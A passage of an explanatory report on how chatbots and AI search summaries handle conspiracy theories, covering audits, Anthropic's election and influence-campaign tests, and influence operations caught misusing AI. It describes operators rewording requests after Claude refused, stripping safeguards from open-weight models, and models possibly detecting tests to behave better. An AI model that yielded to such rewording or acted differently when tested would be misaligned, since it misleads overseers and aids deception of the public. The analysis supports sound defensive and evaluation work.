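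NPR's grading was also stricter. To count as a debunk, an answer had to challenge the false premise at the start, analyse the claim or its source accurately, and reach the right conclusion. NPR called an answer that did only some of this "muddled" and counted it as a failure. For example, Meta AI attributed a story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France to the magazine Le Point, which had never published it. The chatbot did say it could find no official confirmation, but only six paragraphs down, where a reader who stopped early would have missed it.

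For comparison, NPR counted how often the only relevant links on the first page of ordinary search results repeated the falsehood. Chatbots failed completely in fewer cases. The AI summaries that search engines place above their results did worse than either. Google objected that the questions were rare and unlike normal use. That is a fair objection to using the results to estimate how often the public reads falsehoods, but it matters less for judging whether the summaries can handle a false premise.

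NewsGuard has a commercial interest in this subject. It sells products against disinformation, as Lacombled notes in *Misinformed AI*, and licenses its data to AI companies, so a high failure rate also helps advertise what it sells. Its catalogue of claims is proprietary, but it offers newer claims and prompts to researchers who want to check its findings. In the joint test, NPR graded the answers itself, using NewsGuard's fact-checks.

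### A casually curious user

In *Just Asking Questions*, FitzGerald, Riedlinger and colleagues (2026) at Queensland University of Technology in Australia studied how chatbots respond to someone who has heard about a conspiracy theory from a friend and is curious about it. In late 2024, they asked seven chatbots 5 to 15 questions about each of nine theories. Five were old, such as those about the Kennedy assassination and chemicals sprayed from aircraft. Four were recent, including a claim that Democrats had created and steered Hurricane Milton, which had struck Florida that October.

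The researchers recorded which of ten features each answer had, without setting a pass mark. The features included countering the theory with facts, recommending reliable sources, expressing disapproval and presenting the theory as an equal alternative to the established account. This method captures answers that do several things at once. For example, Grok's "Fun Mode" could claim to have debunked a 9/11 theory and then direct the user to websites that promoted it.

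All seven chatbots tended to counter the theories with facts, but how firmly they did so varied by chatbot and by theory. They responded with the most disapproval to theories with a racist element. On the Kennedy assassination, every chatbot presented other explanations as possible. Gemini avoided politics altogether and gave a stock reply to 36 questions. FitzGerald and colleagues inferred from these patterns that companies protect particular topics one at a time, and argued that this approach can never keep up with new theories.

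Their results on new theories are more mixed than that conclusion suggests. The chatbots were less effective against claims that Donald Trump had staged an assassination attempt or rigged the 2024 election. However, they countered the Hurricane Milton theory about as firmly as the old ones, even though it was only weeks old. This is probably because people have claimed for decades that governments control the weather, so a model could use what it had learned about older versions. Gemini's refusal to discuss elections may explain some of the weakness on the Trump theories.

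Leading questions made little difference in this audit. Chatbots countered the theory in 78 per cent of answers to leading questions and 73 per cent of answers to neutral ones, while Le Chat did far worse on leading questions. The chatbots and the grading differed, but the theory's fame may also explain part of the gap. The premise that the CIA killed Kennedy is easy to recognize as a conspiracy theory, but a premise about last week's war news may show no sign of being false. If so, a leading question about the invented town's secret plan would be more like one about the war news.

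The models in that audit are all out of date, and each question had no follow-up, whereas a determined user would have kept asking. A second Queensland audit covered four chatbots and nine languages. FitzGerald reports in *Do generative AI chatbots keep us safe from conspiracy theories?* that safeguards were consistently weaker in languages with less training text, such as Irish.

### Google's summaries and the 15-minute city

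For *Google's AI overviews reinforce some conspiracy theories*, Kasianenko, Nagappa and Gardam spent a week in January 2026 collecting the first page of Google results for searches about 15-minute cities, the planning idea behind the Oxford story, and chemtrails, the chemicals supposedly sprayed from aircraft. Some searches used neutral words and others used words a believer might choose, such as "segregation". They found that Google's AI summaries generally debunked the theories when the search wording was conspiratorial, though often in little more than a sentence. But 12.5 per cent of the summaries about 15-minute cities presented the false claims as one side of a legitimate debate.

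The summaries handled chemtrails better, and Google has had longer to work on that subject. Researchers criticized its chemtrail search results in 2015, and Google then moved the worst ones down the page. Kasianenko and colleagues conclude that Google could build similar protection for newer theories. Two topics are too few to show that a theory's age explains the difference, but the result fits what happens with claim matching.

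The 12.5 per cent figure depends on a difficult judgement. In the researchers' example, a summary compares 15-minute cities with "smart cities", which use sensors and other technology, and adds that critics focus on control and that the line between convenience and surveillance can blur. The researchers judged that this supports a conspiracy theory, but a civil liberties group might call it a fair description of a real concern about cameras that read number plates. Graders who knew only the theory would probably mark the summary differently from graders who also knew the ordinary objections.

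### Anthropic's election tests

Company tests can cover more than audits can, because a company can examine a model before release and turn off its safeguards. In April 2026, Anthropic reported three kinds of election-related tests.

The first test used the 600 election requests mentioned earlier, each sent on its own. Half were harmful, such as attempts to get election misinformation, and half were legitimate, such as requests for campaign material or civic education. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all 600 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8 per cent, or all but one. Anthropic did not say whether Sonnet had carried out a harmful request or declined a legitimate one. The even split is a strength of the test, because a model that refused everything would score only 50 per cent.

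The second test simulated longer conversations in which someone builds an influence operation step by step. Opus responded appropriately 94 per cent of the time and Sonnet 90 per cent. These lower scores are probably the more realistic ones, because a hostile user need not reveal the whole plan in one message. Such a user can also try again. If 6 per cent of conversations go wrong and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

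1 − 0.94ⁿ

The chance of at least one success is 46 per cent for ten attempts and 71 per cent for twenty. These figures assume that attempts are independent, but a model that refuses a plan once will probably refuse a similar one. The test also did not include Anthropic's monitoring of the models after release.

In the third test, a model had to plan and run a whole campaign without a person prompting each step. *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, a summary of this evaluation, describes a simulated social media platform where moderators and opponents pushed back. One scenario was a campaign of fake grassroots posts to discourage people from voting. With training and safeguards, the latest models refused nearly every task. Without them, only Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview completed more than half the tasks. Anthropic judged that even these two would need substantial human direction.

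The comparison shows that the two strongest models were able to comply but refused. It also suggests what someone could do with a similarly capable model that had not been trained to refuse.

### What no failures in 300 trials means

Opus 4.7's perfect score includes 300 harmful requests with no failures. Its true failure rate could still be above zero, because a rare failure may not turn up in 300 attempts. If the model fails on a share p of such requests, the probability of no failures in 300 independent trials is (1 − p)³⁰⁰.

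| True failure rate | Chance of no failures in 300 trials |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 74% |
| 0.5% | 22% |
| 1% | 5% |
| 2% | 0.2% |

Statisticians commonly rule out a failure rate if it would produce such a clean result less than 5 per cent of the time. The highest rate that survives this rule is the solution of:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

A perfect score on 300 requests is therefore compatible with a true failure rate of about 1 per cent. At that rate, the model would carry out about 1,000 of every 100,000 such requests. After n trials without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3/n, so ruling out a rate above 0.1 per cent would take about 3,000 trials without a failure. Alexa+ had no failures on 20 hostile prompts, which is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 14 per cent.

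The calculation also assumes that the test requests are a random sample of the requests that matter, but testers write or select them, so the sample is never random. The 1 per cent figure applies only to requests like those in the test, which all concerned elections.

### Repairing the test instead of the model

Companies use failed tests to improve their products. They can add a failed request and a better answer to the training examples, write a new instruction or filter rule, or change which websites the model consults. Mistral told Lin and Blachez that it removes disinformation sources from its training data and blocks untrustworthy sites during conversations.

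Some repairs are much narrower. After NPR sent Microsoft the searches that its summaries had failed on, those searches stopped producing summaries. Google had already updated some of its answers. Repeating the same test would give a better score, even if the products were no better at handling other falsehoods.

Scores can also improve even if nobody has fixed the model's safeguards. NPR cites research by Morgan Wack, who studies digital persuasion at the University of Zurich, and others. The research found that once fact-checks enter a model's training data, its answers on the same claims may improve greatly. NewsGuard likewise warns that repeating an audit weeks later will probably give different results, partly because more debunks will have appeared by then. Testers therefore need claims that they have kept secret or collected recently.

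Tests that use recent claims still do not cover original ones. NewsGuard catalogues claims that are provably false, and NPR's graders compared every answer with a fact-check, so neither test can include a story that nobody has checked. NewsGuard went slightly beyond provable falsehoods in the July audit, when Lin and Blachez counted stock phrases of Chinese propaganda, such as a declaration that American hegemony is over. The phrases appeared in 7 per cent of English answers and 18 per cent of Mandarin ones. But this count also relied on a list of known wording, which would not include a new story.

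### Testing stories that have no answer key

To test original narratives, testers would have to create their own answer key. They could invent fifty towns and write a file on each with everything there is to know, such as council minutes, contracts and the consultant's travel records. Most files would contain no sign of a secret plan. Some would reveal a real plot, as in Bridgegate, so that a model that dismissed every suspicion would lose points too.

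For each town, the testers would send several requests based on the same facts: the shopkeeper's complaint, a reporter's questions about the contract, a labelled short story and an article that implies the plan. They would send each request several times and, for comparison, add matching requests about a recorded falsehood, such as the Oxford story. Yu and colleagues come closest to such a test, but they used single invented claims rather than stories.

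Grading is the hardest part, since checking sentences one by one would pass the article that implies the plan. It would be better to measure what readers conclude. One group could read only the article and another the complete file, and both would estimate the probability of a secret plan:

misleading effect = average estimate after the article − average estimate after the file

The numbers in this example are invented:

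| Text | After the text | After the file | Misleading effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article implying a plan that does not exist | 45% | 5% | 40 points |
| Shopkeeper's complaint | 8% | 5% | 3 points |
| Report on a real plot | 70% | 75% | −5 points |

A pass mark of 10 points would separate the first text from the other two, which the rules for adding up checked claims could not do. The testers would still have to choose that number, and a lower one would flag a larger number of honest texts. Using invented towns also keeps readers from forming false beliefs about a real council.

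Human readers are expensive. If individual estimates typically lie about 30 points from the average, 100 readers would be needed to estimate the average for one text to within about 6 points. Fifty towns with four texts each would need 20,000 readings of the texts alone. A company would want a model to do most of this grading. But most of the models in Hu and colleagues' test accepted true fragments as support for a rumour, and a model that does this would pass the misleading article. Testers would first have to show that the model's grades agree with human readers' grades on texts it had not seen.

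A web search would soon show that an invented town does not exist, so a model with search might reasonably treat the request as fiction. Testers could give the model a simulated search tool, as Anthropic did with its simulated social network, but the model might still detect the test and behave better than usual. Asking for one story about each of fifty towns would be much more informative than asking for fifty about one town, because failures on the same town are likely to have the same cause.

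Companies describe their own tests in system cards, the reports they publish alongside new models. The abstract of Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 lists evaluations of safeguards, user wellbeing, honesty, agentic safety and dangerous capabilities, among others. These headings are too broad to show whether any test used newly invented stories. The influence-campaign test in the Mythos Preview system card comes closer to testing original narratives, since a model that runs a campaign has to produce its own material. It measured whether the model could complete the campaign against a platform's defences. Anthropic could extend it by giving readers the resulting posts and a file of the facts, and asking them what they believe.

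## Monitoring accounts, and models outside a company's control

Testers try out what a hostile user might ask for, while account monitoring deals with what real users have already asked for.

### What an account shows that one article does not

If one account requests forty versions of the article about the invented town's secret plan, each under a different reporter's name, the reporters are probably not real. The company can act on that without deciding whether the article's claims about the cameras are true.

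Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a September report on operations the company had disrupted since December 2025, contains examples of most of the signs investigators look for. An operator in Bangladesh used a program to request fake news from Claude in identical batches of 15 headlines, three full stories and 15 image descriptions. In another case, about 70 websites posing as independent local newsrooms published nearly identical articles about the conflict between the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other on 11 September 2025. Anthropic traced the sites to a French advertising agency and found that their journalists did not exist.

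Users also reveal their purpose. The Bangladeshi operator wrote that "no one knows the news is fake". Some operators also use a chatbot to help report on their work to the organization that employs them. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that had ChatGPT polish such reports, which showed OpenAI how the operators were trying to stay hidden.

Grouping texts by account also reduces the false alarms that make filters so hard to use. Take the earlier example of 1,000,000 political texts, 1,000 of them deceptive, and a filter that classifies 95 per cent of both kinds correctly. Suppose 100,000 accounts each ordered ten texts, and all the deceptive texts came from 100 of those accounts. Staff look only at accounts with at least five flagged texts. The chance that an honest account reaches five is:

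P(at least 5 of 10) = sum of C(10, j) × 0.05ʲ × 0.95¹⁰⁻ʲ for j = 5 to 10 ≈ 0.00006

Here C(10, j) is the number of ways to choose j texts out of ten. About six of the 99,900 honest accounts would reach the threshold, as would practically all of the 100 deceptive ones. The same filter applied to single texts flagged 49,950 honest texts.

This calculation makes monitoring look more accurate than it is, because it assumes that false alarms are independent. A campaigner who writes about traffic cameras all week may set off the filter every time for the same reason. Repetition doesn't prove deception either. An operator in Kenya used one template for both fake grassroots posts and shop advertising, and a sports desk that turns results into match reports also sends hundreds of requests in one format. A person who requests a single misleading article never reaches five flags.

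### Why a ban usually comes after the text

An account looks suspicious only after its user has generated several texts, and the user already has those texts by then. Investigators then need time to find linked accounts and work out who is behind them. A ban prevents further articles from that account but doesn't remove earlier ones from circulation. The Bangladeshi operator had a program for scheduling YouTube videos a month ahead, so queued videos could have kept appearing after Anthropic closed the accounts, unless YouTube removed them.

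Anthropic notes that a social media company usually sees an operation only once its content is circulating, while the maker of a model can see people planning it and choosing targets. That is a real advantage, but whether the intervention counts as early depends on whether one measures audience or output. Anthropic wrote that it had disrupted the French agency's network early, before it could build a real audience, but by then the network had published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages.

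Operators can also delay detection by spreading their work over many accounts. The operation in Bangladesh used 29 accounts to produce at least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories. At 15 headlines and three stories a batch, that is about 100 batches, or three to four per account. Anthropic expects the people behind the operation to try again with new accounts, and has built tools to detect the pattern they left.

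Monitoring caught people whom refusals had only slowed down. Claude refused several requests from a commercial platform aimed at Malaysian voters, including one after it had identified a document as political defamation, but the operators carried on with milder wording. In the Central African Republic, Claude refused to help name real people as militants, a label that could have led security forces to act against them. The operator attributed the story to anonymous sources instead. Anthropic later removed both accounts. A ban at least forces a persistent user to start again, rather than just rework a refused request.

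Anthropic cannot follow an operation once its content is live, so it depends on public research and other companies to find out what happened next. Sometimes it also needs their help to find the operation. All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group, alerted it to the Central African case, and a tip from OpenAI led it to the Kenyan one.

### Nine operations and their audiences

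Anthropic's report describes nine influence operations. The company rated their reach on the Breakout Scale, published by the Brookings Institution. The scale runs from Category One, for content confined to one community on one platform, to Category Six.

| Operation | What it produced or ran | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Operator in Bangladesh promoting the Awami League party | At least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories | Three |
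| French advertising agency | At least 8,913 articles on about 70 fake news sites | Two |
| Commercial platform aimed at Malaysian voters | About 1,000 fake accounts on X, a fake news site and false dossiers | Two |
| Russian operation in the Central African Republic | Daily content for an FM radio station | Four |
| People supplying Russian state media | Articles, captions and broadcast scripts | Not rated |
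| Three Iranian state-aligned institutions | Campaign plans, manuals and posts | Three |
| Network aligned with an exiled Iranian opposition group | A cloned activist's account and invented spokespeople | Two |
| Operator in Kenya | Posts in batches of 50 | One |
| Operation that Anthropic linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates | About 300 fake influencer accounts and ghost-written UN testimony | Three |

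The Malaysian dossiers are probably the closest to the invented town's secret plan. They accused an opposition politician and civil society groups of things for which Anthropic found no basis. For much of its material, the French network instead rewrote real news stories with a political slant, sometimes slanting the same story in opposite directions for different audiences. A database of known falsehoods would be little use against these rewritten stories.

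Most of the content drew little or no real engagement. Anthropic found the widest genuine reach where state media, whose audiences predated Claude, distributed the material by radio, satellite and television. For example, a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova used Claude to turn local news and opposition posts into Russian-language articles for Sputnik's Telegram channel and the news agency RIA Novosti. Even in the state media cases, Anthropic could match only some of Claude's text with published items, which ranged from a Telegram post with about 2,000 views to copy that went on air. It could not tell how much of the outlets' total output came from Claude.

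The ratings are inexact. OpenAI describes Category Three as activity on several platforms with some signs of breakout to real audiences. Anthropic gave the Bangladeshi operation the same rating because matching videos appeared on several platforms, although it found no evidence that they reached anyone beyond the channels and accounts that posted them.

### What OpenAI and Google found

OpenAI's latest threat report on influence operations, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (8 October 2026), is less reassuring about their reach. It covers one Russian and one Iranian case. In the Russian case, operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated this operation Category Five, the highest rating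 it has given to an operation it disrupted. In the Iranian case, operators placed nearly 100 articles under the names of seven invented Western journalists, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026).

The Russian operators used ChatGPT for little of their public writing. They mostly used it to write reports to their superiors, though they also used it to create fake leaked documents. Antoniuk (2026) explains in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that local employees who apparently did not know they were working for Russians produced much of the centre's research.

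The operators' reports claimed that news outlets had picked up their false stories. Because the operators had a reason to exaggerate to their bosses, OpenAI investigated the impact itself. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), OpenAI found that campaigns to place stories in established media appeared to have reached more people than those that relied on fake social media accounts. This agrees with Anthropic's exception for state media, since in both cases the audience came from an existing outlet.

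Google's most recent report appeared on 16 November 2026. The *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) covers the misuse of other companies' tools as well as Gemini, so it can include activity that a company watching only its own model would miss. Its emphasis also differs, as Google's summary, *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), is about autonomous cyberattacks and the products Google offers against them. In the tracker's February edition, Google had not yet seen influence operators gain any breakthrough capability from AI. By May, it was describing "industrial-scale" use of generative models by hostile groups in general. The two findings are compatible because a group can use a model on an industrial scale to save labour without persuading more people.

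### What a list of caught operations leaves out

All these cases come from companies that caught someone using AI and chose to report it. Anthropic says it picked the most notable and novel activity, not typical misuse. Nobody can use such a list to calculate what share of operations the company catches.

The list can also make operators look more careless than they are, because careless ones, such as the person in Bangladesh who put "fake_news" in the name of a program, may be easier to catch. Suppose 100 careless and 100 careful operations use a model, and the company catches 50 of the careless ones and five of the careful ones. A reader of the list might conclude that about nine in ten operators are careless, when the true share is half.

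The finding of low engagement could be wrong in either direction. Companies stop some operations before they can find an audience, which makes those operations look weaker than they might have become. But an operation that reaches millions attracts journalists and rival investigators, so successful operations may be more likely to end up in a report. Companies also want their monitoring to look effective without making their product look dangerous, and reporting an operation they caught before anyone noticed it achieves both.

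One company also sees only part of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a fake think tank that claimed to be based in Israel and published an index of national sovereignty favourable to Russia. The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write social media posts promoting the site. The site's articles came from elsewhere, and 34 of the 36 that OpenAI sampled were copies of other people's work. The posts led OpenAI to the whole operation, but if the operators had written them by hand or with another company's model, OpenAI might have seen nothing. In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2026), OpenAI warned that operators may use different models at different stages of their work.

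### Models that no company supervises

One case in that February report shows that a user whom ChatGPT refuses can turn to models OpenAI doesn't control. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026), ChatGPT refused to help a person associated with Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. The same person had ChatGPT edit status reports on a much larger effort. Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026) reports that this effort involved hundreds of people, thousands of fake accounts and AI models running on the operators' own machines. The article also mentions plans for a large influence operation relying partly on Chinese open-weight models.

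Once people run an open-weight model on their own computers, its maker has no accounts to monitor, so it cannot see someone generating forty versions of an article or ban them. The only remaining safeguard is the model's training, and anyone who has the parameters can retrain the model until it no longer refuses. Many users would not need to, because several open-weight models hardly ever refused in Macko's tests. The models Corso and colleagues tested included a copy of Gemma 3 without its safeguards.

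The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by months. That gap may matter for difficult programming, but it hardly matters for writing a convincing news story. In experiments by Williams and colleagues, participants usually thought a person had written text that came from Llama 3, an open-weight model from 2024. Safeguards that exist only on the leading companies' services therefore cannot stop someone who runs a model privately from generating such stories.

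Other people prefer a ready-made website. In *Uncensored AI*, a Euronews article from June 2026, Thomas and Schumann tested a chatbot of the same name, which its makers advertise as free of censorship. It usually supported common falsehoods when asked about them. It called the "great replacement" a documented EU policy and claimed that the EU rigs its members' elections, but it sometimes gave a more careful answer to the same question. The journalists asked about familiar theories and did not request new ones.

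The service's operator could monitor its users but has little commercial reason to ban them for conspiracy theories. NewsGuard, whose findings prompted the article, found that American influencers with a combined 3.4 million followers on X had shared screenshots of the chatbot's answers as if they were evidence. One of those answers blamed Israeli intelligence for the killing of Charlie Kirk. The chatbot gave the influencers, who already had an audience, what looked like independent confirmation.

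### Whether more text means more influence

Generating articles with a model saves labour but does not bring them readers. At five articles a day, one person would need nearly eight years of work to write the French network's 8,913 articles. If each article had 100 real readers, an invented and perhaps generous figure, the network would have had about 890,000 readings in total, less than 2 per cent of the audience for a single Chicago Tribune headline about the doctor who died after a vaccination.

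The effect of a campaign depends on two quantities:

average effect on the population = share of people reached × average effect on those reached

Most experiments measure the second, which can be large in conversations with a chatbot. Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI models with several kinds of human persuader in 18,978 conversations. The models moved opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than 56 elite debaters did, although the debaters included four world champions, chose the policy issues, and had three weeks' notice and about eight hours of paid preparation. The models also beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points on policy issues and raised more than three times as much money for Save the Children as canvassers did.

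The models' advantage came from how fast they write. When the researchers limited a model to the message length and pace of a human, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Producing a lot of text quickly therefore adds persuasive power in a conversation, where someone is already paying attention, but not in an article on an unread website. The participants had also agreed to take part for pay, and the typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions are hard to reproduce elsewhere.

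Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, measured both quantities together. They built a chatbot and had 3,160 registered voters from three American states use it for four weeks to become familiar with it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever it could do so naturally. Another group used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation on the subject. A control group received no persuasion.

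| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support in a hypothetical vote | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

A standard deviation measures how spread out people's opinions are around the average. The covert effect on attitudes was just large enough to be statistically significant, but the 1-point change in the vote could easily be due to chance.

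The chatbot had few chances to argue. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had had a conversation that mentioned basic income. The researchers then added an economic news story and suggested topics to the app, and even so, 40 per cent of the group never saw a mention. Being in the covert group raised the share of people who heard the chatbot argue its side by 51 percentage points. The average effect on those people was therefore about:

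0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07

Scarcity explains only part of the weak result, because 0.07 is still about a fifth of the open conversation's effect. A passing remark is also weaker than a sustained argument, and the covert mentions came to about 54 words in a typical conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. Users noticed too, rating the covert chatbot as somewhat more biased than the control group rated the ordinary one, and they were less willing to recommend it.

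Someone alarmed by these results can point out that a model now argues better than a champion debater and can run without a break. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that spreading disinformation no longer requires many skilled workers. Velez and colleagues deliberately gave their chatbot restrained instructions, and a company or government could use more forceful ones. They accept that even an effect as small as the one they found might matter in a close election. People also talk to chatbots more every year, which creates more chances to persuade them. The operations with the widest reach, in the Central African Republic and Latin America, show that some operators can already reach the public.

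A sceptic can reply that operators have always been short of readers rather than articles. In the cases that Anthropic describes, thousands of machine-written articles attracted almost no readers. In Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up, most of the models' effect had disappeared within ten months. An operator who argues harder to make up for this becomes easier to notice. Velez and colleagues conclude that laboratory studies probably overstate the danger, because persuasive conversations are rare in ordinary life.

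For national politics, the current evidence better supports the sceptical reading, with an important exception for anyone who controls a broadcaster or can place stories in one. But neither experiment tested misleading stories as such. Velez and colleagues studied a company steering its own users on a policy question, which is a different threat from a user who asks a model for an article and posts it elsewhere.

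The sceptical argument is also weaker for a small town, where a few local Facebook groups may include nearly everyone who cares about the traffic filters. Neighbours also pass on what alarms them, as they did in Oxford. Someone who wanted to spread the story of a secret plan there would need only one convincing article and membership of the right group, and one article is too little for account monitoring to detect.
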